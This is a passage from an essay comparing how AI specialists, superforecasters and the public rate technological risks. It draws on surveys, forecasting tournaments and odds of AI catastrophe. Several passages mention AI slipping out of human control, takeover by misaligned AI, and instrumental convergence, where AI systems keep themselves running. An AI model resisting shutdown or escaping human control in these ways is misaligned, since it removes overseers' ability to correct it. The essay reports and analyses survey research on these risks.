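The differences were small, however. Which group an expert belonged to explained only about 4% of the variation in overall risk ratings, and it had no significant effect once Beaudrie and colleagues allowed for sex, education, discipline and employer. Adjusting for discipline may hide some of the effect of the job, because most developers were physical scientists and most safety scientists were not. Even so, a difference this small could hardly reverse the large gaps between experts and the public over nuclear power or pesticides.

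Studying harm does not reliably make people more worried than the public, either. Toxicologists have been calmer about chemicals than the public in every survey described so far. In the 2004 Canadian survey, toxicologists rated the risks of pesticides and GM food lower than physicians did, while physicians gave lower ratings to X-rays, vaccines and blood transfusions. Each profession seems to have been more relaxed about the risks it knew best. The recombinant DNA and mirror life warnings are even harder to explain by profession, because some of the people who raised the alarm were building the technology.

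Novelty explains those two warnings better, but it cannot explain smoking or GM food, which was new when Swedish experts rated it much less risky than the public did. Beaudrie and colleagues' results suggest a narrower rule. Experts who thought the risks of nanomaterials were new and poorly understood tended to give higher risk ratings (a correlation of 0.39), while those who thought the materials' properties and benefits were new did not (−0.01). Specialists may therefore worry when they lack a way to judge the harm, and worry less as they learn more, as the molecular biologists did. But the experts answered all these questions in one survey, and someone who already thinks nanomaterials are dangerous may also be more likely to say that science doesn't understand them.

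The public's familiarity or inattention could explain all four cases in which specialists worried more. The explanation is partly circular, because calling a hazard "unnoticed" can simply mean that the public isn't worried about it. It also fails for alcohol and suntanning, which are as familiar as smoking. Canadian experts and the public gave motor vehicles almost the same rating (3.16 and 3.20), although few hazards are more familiar.

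Capon and colleagues, who measured familiarity separately from worry, found that Australians who knew nothing about nanotechnology before the interview were more likely to see a risk in it than those who had read or talked about it. Unfamiliarity evidently doesn't keep people from worrying about a technology once someone describes it to them. Specialists may therefore worry more than the public about a new technology only until the public hears of it, which took no more than a few years in the case of recombinant DNA.

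## AI: specialists rate it less risky than the public does

By August 2024, 93% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about artificial intelligence, and 40% had heard a lot, up from 26% in December 2022. Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38% to 51%. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which researchers asked the public and people who work on AI the same questions.

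The public sample was 5,410 adults. The 1,013 specialists all lived in the United States and had presented or written papers for one or more of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Some of the conferences covered technical research, and others covered business, ethics or government.

| Answer | Public | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
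| AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
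| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The first six rows follow the same pattern as surveys about nuclear power and chemicals. The question about major harm is closest to the older risk questions, and 46% of specialists thought such harm unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. Many lay people were unsure or chose a middle answer, so the public was less reassured than the specialists but not convinced that major harm was likely.

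Specialists were calmer about AI than the public, even though more of them expected it to reduce employment in some occupations. Among specialists, 62% thought it would reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and they were also more likely to expect losses among lawyers. Yet only 39% of specialists expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public. Similarly, Swedish nuclear specialists had thought that nuclear waste would stay dangerous for longer than the public thought, but they worried less about burying it.

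### Shared worries

The two groups agreed about several of AI's effects on public life. Only 11% of specialists and 9% of the public thought AI would be good for elections, and specialists were more likely to think it would harm them (61% compared with 50%). Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, shows that both groups worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

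These answers make it hard to attribute the gap to differences in trust in the people who manage the technology, as American researchers did for nuclear waste. The specialists had only slightly more confidence in AI companies than the public did, a difference of four points, and 53% of them doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Such small differences can hardly explain the 39-point gap in expectations for the country. Specialists might still trust the science more than the organisations, a distinction Sjöberg drew for nuclear waste, but Pew did not ask about that.

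### Ratings of 71 possible futures

People asked about "AI" may picture anything from a chatbot to a weapon. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany avoided some of this ambiguity in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* by adapting the psychometric paradigm to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The participants were 1,100 Germans, chosen to resemble the country's population, and 119 academic specialists, most of them in Germany.

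Each scale had six positions, which the researchers converted to scores from −100% to +100%. Position $k$ becomes

$$s=\frac{k-3.5}{2.5}\times 100\%$$

so these percentages are not probabilities. A score of zero is the middle of the scale, and 20% is the first position on the high side. The average risk score was 34.7% for the public and 19.3% for the specialists, or about 4.4 and 4.0 on the original scale. Both groups therefore leaned towards "high risk", and they were less than half a position apart. Being a specialist accounted for only about 2% of the variation in risk ratings between participants.

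The averages conceal larger differences in both directions.

| In ten years, AI … | Risk: public | Risk: specialists | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68% | 78% | 68% | 91% |
| prefers certain groups of people | 38% | 62% | 13% | 67% |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 46% | 62% | 55% | 71% |
| decides on medical treatments | 46% | 13% | 30% | 47% |
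| drives cars independently | 36% | −11% | 69% | 60% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57% | 44% | 18% | −24% |
| destroys humanity | 42% | 31% | −20% | −76% |

On average, specialists rated 17 of the 71 statements as riskier than the public did, including several about crime, surveillance and bias. They saw much less risk than the public did in machines that drive, fly or treat patients. Radiation experts had also rated some risks higher than the public did and others lower. Only about 25 AI specialists rated each statement, however, so the results for individual statements are rough.

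The public placed "destroys humanity" just on the unlikely side of the scale, while the specialists placed it near the bottom. The scale does not record the probability either group had in mind, so these ratings cannot be compared with numerical forecasts of catastrophe. Oddly, specialists also rated the end of humanity as less risky than AI in "leadership positions in working life" (45%), presumably because they took into account how unlikely they thought it was.

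Some lay participants may also have answered carelessly. On a scale that went down to −100%, the public gave the destruction of humanity an average usefulness score of −29%, compared with −76% from the specialists. Random answers pull an average towards zero, which would make improbable events look less improbable, but they cannot move it past zero. The public thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI, and the specialists thought it less likely than not, so at least that disagreement seems to be real.

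Brauner and colleagues also examined how people combined risk and benefit into an overall verdict. If $R$ is a person's average risk score, $B$ the average usefulness score and $V$ the average value, all written as decimals, their fitted equations were roughly

$$V_{\text{specialists}}=-0.10-0.20R+0.62B$$

$$V_{\text{public}}=-0.04-0.36R+0.70B$$

Specialists gave usefulness about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave it twice as much. The researchers concluded that specialists discount risk more heavily than the public does.

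The public valued AI less than the specialists did (−0.20 against −0.04) because it saw more risk and less benefit, not because of this difference in weights. Putting the public's average ratings for risk (0.35) and usefulness (−0.05) into the specialists' equation gives −0.20, the same value the public gave. The difference in weights also depends on the method. When the researchers compared statements instead of people, risk counted about equally in the two groups (−0.48 for specialists and −0.50 for the public).

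Members of the public who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64). This link was weaker among the specialists (−0.30). Lay people's answers may therefore depend more on whether they generally like or dislike AI.

### Employers

AI specialists' views differ by employer, but the size of the difference depends on the question. In Pew's survey, 60% of specialists at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The public figure was 59%, almost the same as for university specialists, so on this question employer mattered far more than expertise. In the 1980s, Lynn's question about whether society exaggerated technological risks produced a similar result.

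The difference was much smaller when the question was about AI itself. At private companies, 63% of specialists expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. With about 210 company specialists in the sample, an eight-point difference is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. Leaving out all the company specialists would have narrowed the gap with the public only from 39 points to about 38. Brauner and colleagues surveyed only academic specialists and still found a gap.

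The larger difference over companies' conduct could reflect financial interest, self-selection or inside knowledge. Specialists in both sectors held similar views about the government's ability to regulate AI, which suggests that company employees weren't simply more trusting of institutions.

"Private company" is also a broad category. It includes anyone at a bank or hospital company who spoke at a conference about using AI, and who might have little reason to defend the companies that build the most advanced systems. Pew's figures cannot show what employees of those AI developers think.

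### Sex and race

Women were more wary of AI than men in both of Pew's samples. Among specialists, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. Pew described the gap as wider among specialists, which is true in percentage points, but in both groups men were a little under twice as likely as women to be positive. Expertise evidently didn't remove the difference, just as a scientific career hadn't removed it for nuclear technologies.

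The expert–lay gap also remains within each sex, at 41 points among men and 24 among women. The fact that 74% of the specialists were men therefore explains only a small part of the overall gap.

Female specialists were more worried than male specialists about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, but the two groups were similarly worried about job loss and impersonation. Only 27% of the women thought that AI designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. A woman who expects AI to overlook people like her has a reason to worry about bias even if she has no general fear of technology.

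In January 2026 Magistro, Borwein and colleagues published a study in *PNAS Nexus* that tried to explain women's greater scepticism of AI. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, they used a November 2023 survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians from a volunteer online panel. Participants rated from 0 to 10 whether the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits, and said whether they would prefer a certain $1,000 or an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the certain $1,000 indicates a dislike of risk.

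Women were about 11% more likely than men to think AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (Northeastern Global News). The researchers attributed this partly to women's greater aversion to risk and partly to their greater exposure to AI's possible harms, such as losing a job. Men and women supported AI about equally when the researchers presented gains in employment as certain, but women became more sceptical when the gains were uncertain.

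The difference between women and men disappears under this condition, which counts against the idea that women simply dislike AI. Job exposure to AI is less convincing as a complete explanation, since women saw AI as riskier than men did whether their jobs were likely to benefit from AI or were at risk of automation (Fortune, 2026).

Women worry more than men about some aspects of AI but not others. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men and women on nine measures. Women were more afraid of machines revolting against people, but men were slightly more anxious about being replaced at work and about interacting with AI. The differences were at most about a fifth of a point, and which sex worries more about jobs can easily change from one survey to another.

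Pew's survey of the public did not show the racial part of the white male effect. White adults were the most worried group, with 54% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of both Black and Hispanic adults and 28% of Asian adults. Pew did not publish separate figures for white men. If the gap between white men and white women matched the nine-point gap between men and women overall, about half of white men were more concerned than excited. That would be close to the national average, whereas white men were the least worried group on many older hazards.

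Age may explain part of this result, because older Americans were more worried about AI and white Americans are older on average. But the result fits poorly with explanations based on power and vulnerability. It fits better with Kahan and colleagues' theory, in which white men dismiss a risk only when their standing depends on the activity behind it. In 2024 AI had not clearly become a partisan cause of that kind, since Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to lack confidence in AI companies (60% and 59%).

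Pew's data are not sufficient to test the white male effect among the specialists. Only 2% of them were Black and 5% Hispanic, roughly 20 and 50 people, so Pew did not report the specialists' answers by race. Half of the specialists were Asian, and Asian adults were the most positive group among the public, so the specialists' racial make-up may account for a few more points of the expert–lay gap.

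### Which specialists answer

No list of all AI specialists exists, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of them or check whether those who reply are typical. Pew emailed 7,933 conference authors and speakers, and the response rate was 12%. Either enthusiasts or people alarmed by AI may have been more willing to reply, and the margin of error of about three percentage points does not account for this possible bias. Students made up 40% of the respondents, so many of these specialists were at the start of their careers.

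Brauner and colleagues relied more heavily on personal contacts. They wrote to about 450 researchers, including their own collaborators, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 specialists in the final sample, only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the other 62 said they had basic knowledge or were well informed. Specialists recruited through colleagues may also agree with one another more than specialists in general do.

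*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 specialists in AI risk answered questions over several rounds. All but three had worked on the subject for at least two years, and only nine said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI. Such a panel is well suited to comparing risks, but its average level of concern would be a poor guide to the opinions of AI researchers as a whole, because people who think a technology is harmless seldom make a career of studying its harms.

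A newer comparison shows how much the choice of sample can matter. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people exchange survey responses. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Most people in both groups opposed letting companies train AI on public data without explicit consent, but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public.

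About half of the practitioners (51%) expected AI's long-term effect to be negative, whereas only 15% of Pew's specialists expected a negative effect on the United States. The surveys asked different questions in different countries and years, which makes them hard to compare, but some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion because AI advanced quickly between them. Loakman and Lin's public sample was also unusual, since 30% worked in technology outside AI. Even so, the public was again more pessimistic than the practitioners, with 77% expecting a negative long-term effect.

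## AI: specialists give higher odds of catastrophe than superforecasters do

The German specialists who placed "destroys humanity" near the bottom of a six-step scale may have meant one chance in 50 or one in a million. To get numerical estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part.

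Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about political and economic events no more than two years ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, extinction in general or other subjects. They were not a random sample of their professions. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work to prevent human extinction.

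Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked about catastrophe and extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and counted any fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

### How the tournament worked

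*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the early stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later the organisers encouraged the two groups to share what they knew and argue with each other. There were 59 questions, many covering several dates, and people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

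Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true, but predictions about 2100 can't be checked for decades. For these distant questions, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what other participants will forecast. For example, a biologist might put the chance of extinction at 5% and predict that the typical superforecaster will say 1%. The organisers can check the second number as soon as the superforecasters have answered. Participants could earn bonuses for accurate predictions of this kind and for written arguments that others found persuasive.

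The participants who were best at guessing other people's opinions gave lower odds of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But someone can guess opinions well and still be wrong about the world, and the institute treated the method as an experiment.

### The odds of extinction

The institute reported the median, or middle, answer for each group, which a few extreme answers cannot change much. The table's figures for the public come from a survey of American college graduates who did not take part in the discussions.

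| Median odds of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% |
| From nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2% |

AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. They also gave higher odds of an AI catastrophe, 12% compared with 2.13%. This is the best evidence for the claim that AI reverses the usual pattern, because the people who know the technology best are now the most alarmed by it.

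The reversal depends on comparing specialists with superforecasters. The public's median of 2% was fairly close to the specialists' 3% and more than five times the superforecasters' figure, so the superforecasters were the unusual group. Their talent for prediction makes them unrepresentative of the public, which was more worried about AI than specialists were in the surveys described above.

Some skilled forecasters were more worried. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's, because a takeover need not kill everyone, but it suggests that estimates depend a good deal on which forecasters are asked.

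The superforecasters gave low odds partly because they had doubts about how capable AI would become. They more than quadrupled their odds of extinction from AI when the institute asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspected that participants had looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check a forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also thought other participants' long-range forecasts were higher than they actually were.

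The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. One spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics and had forgotten nearly everything by the time feedback came.

### Nuclear war

Specialists also gave higher odds than superforecasters did of catastrophe and extinction from nuclear weapons. The 13 nuclear specialists' median for extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters', a relative gap about as large as the one over AI. The relative gap for catastrophe was smaller, with specialists at 8% and superforecasters at 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute described the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true when the gaps are measured in percentage points.

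These results are consistent with the older surveys in which specialists were calm about nuclear power. The institute asked only about weapons, and left out reactor accidents because its experts did not consider them a plausible cause of catastrophe. Specialists in nuclear war also have no professional stake in reactors, unlike reactor engineers, who may know little about how wars start.

Specialist knowledge may not explain the gap between the two groups either. The tournament's 45 experts from outside the nuclear field and the study of extinction risk put the odds of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, the same as the nuclear specialists did. They put the odds of extinction at 0.19%, which is below the nuclear specialists' figure but more than twice the superforecasters'. The public gave the highest odds, 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction. Specialists therefore judged the risk of nuclear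 war to be lower than the public did, as they had with nuclear power, and superforecasters judged it to be lower still.

The participants' written arguments, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarised, show how little the historical record could settle. Many forecasters like to start from how often an event has happened before. No nuclear catastrophe on the tournament's scale has ever happened, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Some participants turned to the "rule of three", which gives an upper limit for the probability of something that has never occurred. If an event has a chance $p$ of happening each year, the chance of $n$ years without it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

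$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 77 years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the yearly risk is about 3.9%. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a yearly risk of 3.9% gives a 95% chance of catastrophe. History alone is therefore compatible with a chance anywhere from near zero to near certainty, so participants had to rely on other considerations.

Participants who gave higher odds tended to put more weight on the Cold War's near misses. Estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on views about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if explosions filled the atmosphere with soot. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Participants who doubted extinction also noted that a war between great powers would mostly strike the northern hemisphere and would probably spare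 remote Pacific islands.

### How the question changes the public's answer

The public's median of 2% for extinction from AI may reflect the answer format more than people's beliefs. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave members of the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

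The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was now 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate had fallen by a factor of

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{50}=600{,}000$$

or nearly six orders of magnitude. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Wording had also changed people's estimates of deaths from influenza, but only about sixtyfold.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as about the lowest sensible answer, while people who have just read examples about lightning and presidents may feel that an unlikely event needs a number in the millions. Both groups may have meant only that extinction was possible but very unlikely.

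When asked for odds, the public gave a median more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. In the other format, the public looks nearly as alarmed as the specialists. The institute's tournament doesn't show how specialists or superforecasters would have answered the follow-up. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the new format to affect them less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a smaller effect could matter, because the gap between the two groups over extinction from AI would have disappeared if the new format had lowered the specialists' median by a factor of eight and left the superforecasters' unchanged.

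In another poll, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was only about 1%. Both figures are accurate summaries of the responses, so how worried the public appears depends on which one a report cites.

A poll question about extinction from AI also cannot show whether people had thought about it before. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* avoided this problem by asking 300 people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. About a quarter included AI, robots or computers. This measures which risks come to mind but not how likely people think they are, since someone could list AI third while thinking extinction almost impossible.

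### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared these answers with the forecasts from 2022. AI had advanced faster than either group expected, and superforecasters had underestimated its progress more.

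| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each of these outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise all of them. The evidence in the specialists' favour is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were independent. The specialists themselves had also given each outcome less than an even chance.

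The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

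The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

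The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero. Those who did best by 2025 were neither especially worried nor especially calm about 2100, so the early results do not yet show whose odds of extinction to trust. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

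Later forecasts of AI progress had similar errors. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggested that readers could have done well by reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

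### The expert panel in 2026

The institute began a larger project in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts are a broader group than the AI specialists in the tournament. For example, the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. *Wave 2* also had answers from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

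Superforecasters used to expect less from AI than experts did, but that gap has largely closed. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when each group expected AI to reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Dates for artificial general intelligence were also similar, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists.

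The ninth survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered potential harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported the median odds that, by the end of 2050, a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems.

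The order of the groups differs from the tournament's. Superforecasters gave the highest odds, slightly above the experts, and the public gave by far the lowest. The threshold is much lower, since a plane crash can kill 50 people and a catastrophe in the tournament's sense would kill some 800 million. Someone can expect AI to cause a serious accident and still think it very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

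In the previous survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The public was more pessimistic about AI overall but less inclined to expect a major accident. People who doubt that AI will become very capable may expect neither great benefits nor great disasters from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes that AI would directly cause. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without any assumption about progress. In the other two rows, the experts assumed either that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030 or that by then it would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

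| Experts' median odds of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the odds by five over the longer periods and by about 12 before 2030. Experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

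The experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, but the panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament drew heavily on people already concerned about extinction. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that specialists have become less worried. The institute's summaries give these catastrophe odds only for experts, so we can't tell from them whether superforecasters still gave much lower odds in 2026. Experts and superforecasters answered similarly about the smaller disaster and the arrival of general AI, which makes a narrower gap plausible but doesn't establish it.

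AI systems now make such forecasts too. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability, and in September the institute published catastrophe forecasts from four leading models. Their combined estimate for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the experts' at every date. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The ForecastBench result is a reason to take these forecasts seriously, but success on questions with early answers is little evidence that a model's odds for 2100 are accurate, just as it was for the tournament participants.

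### Employers and definitions

The panel also allows a comparison of experts by employer, though mostly on how fast AI will progress. After the panel's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. By contrast, toxicologists' views differed by affiliation, and Pew found that university specialists trusted AI companies less than company specialists did. But predicting what AI will be able to do is a different task from judging its safety, and with about 60 people in some of the groups, only fairly large differences would be easy to detect.

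Unlike the rest of industry, the leaders of the foremost AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert. At least one has also given far higher odds of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Some specialist surveys report much higher odds than the panel's because they define "catastrophe" more mildly. In the Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The specialists judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that they put all 24 above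 5% even assuming practical precautions. A financial loss that would count as a catastrophe in that study would only just count as a "major harm event" in the institute's survey.

Researchers can also support restrictions without giving any odds. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could reasonably hold that view, since few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing.

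## What a reversed gap can and cannot show

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. How much this gap should worry other people depends on its cause. The specialists may have understood a danger that the superforecasters missed. But people who already fear AI may also be more likely to become specialists, or to spend four months on a forecasting tournament. In that case, the specialists' estimates would be high even if their work had taught them nothing about the danger.

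### What specialists know

AI specialists see how developers train AI systems, how the systems fail and how quickly they improve. This seems to help them predict progress, since they gave higher odds than superforecasters did to advances that AI later made. If knowledge also explains the odds they give to catastrophe, the specialists who know most about AI's dangers should be the most worried, people should become more worried as they learn, and superforecasters who hear the specialists' reasons should move closer to the specialists' estimates.

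*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether knowledge and worry go together. The survey went to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) and "instrumental convergence" (the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running). Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well.

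The people who knew these ideas least were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly and negatively (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

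Field suggested that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and worry doesn't establish this, because worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, or both may come from joining a community whose members share a vocabulary and an outlook. Familiarity with a theory tends to go with belief in it, whether or not the theory is true. People who know the term "herd immunity" are probably more likely than others to favour vaccination, and people who know the term "Saturn return" are probably more likely to believe in astrology.

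The sample makes the problem worse. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their average answers are consistent with there being only seven of them. If those seven knew the vocabulary well and were very worried, they could account for much of such a weak correlation. The most worried participants also knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so they knew more about AI only in one sense.

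A randomised part of the survey avoids some of these difficulties. Each participant read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Their opinions changed little, and Field found no reliable difference between the passages. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning the arguments makes specialists worry. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of work.

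A livelier event at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect. Nate Soares, who leads an AI safety organisation and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, and a discussion of arguments on both sides followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

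The experts had presumably heard the arguments before. Newcomers' reactions show that the case for worry can persuade people, but not that it is right. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject was unrelated to people's estimates, which seems to contradict Field. However, people who had never heard the arguments and people who knew them but dismissed them had little reason to attend.

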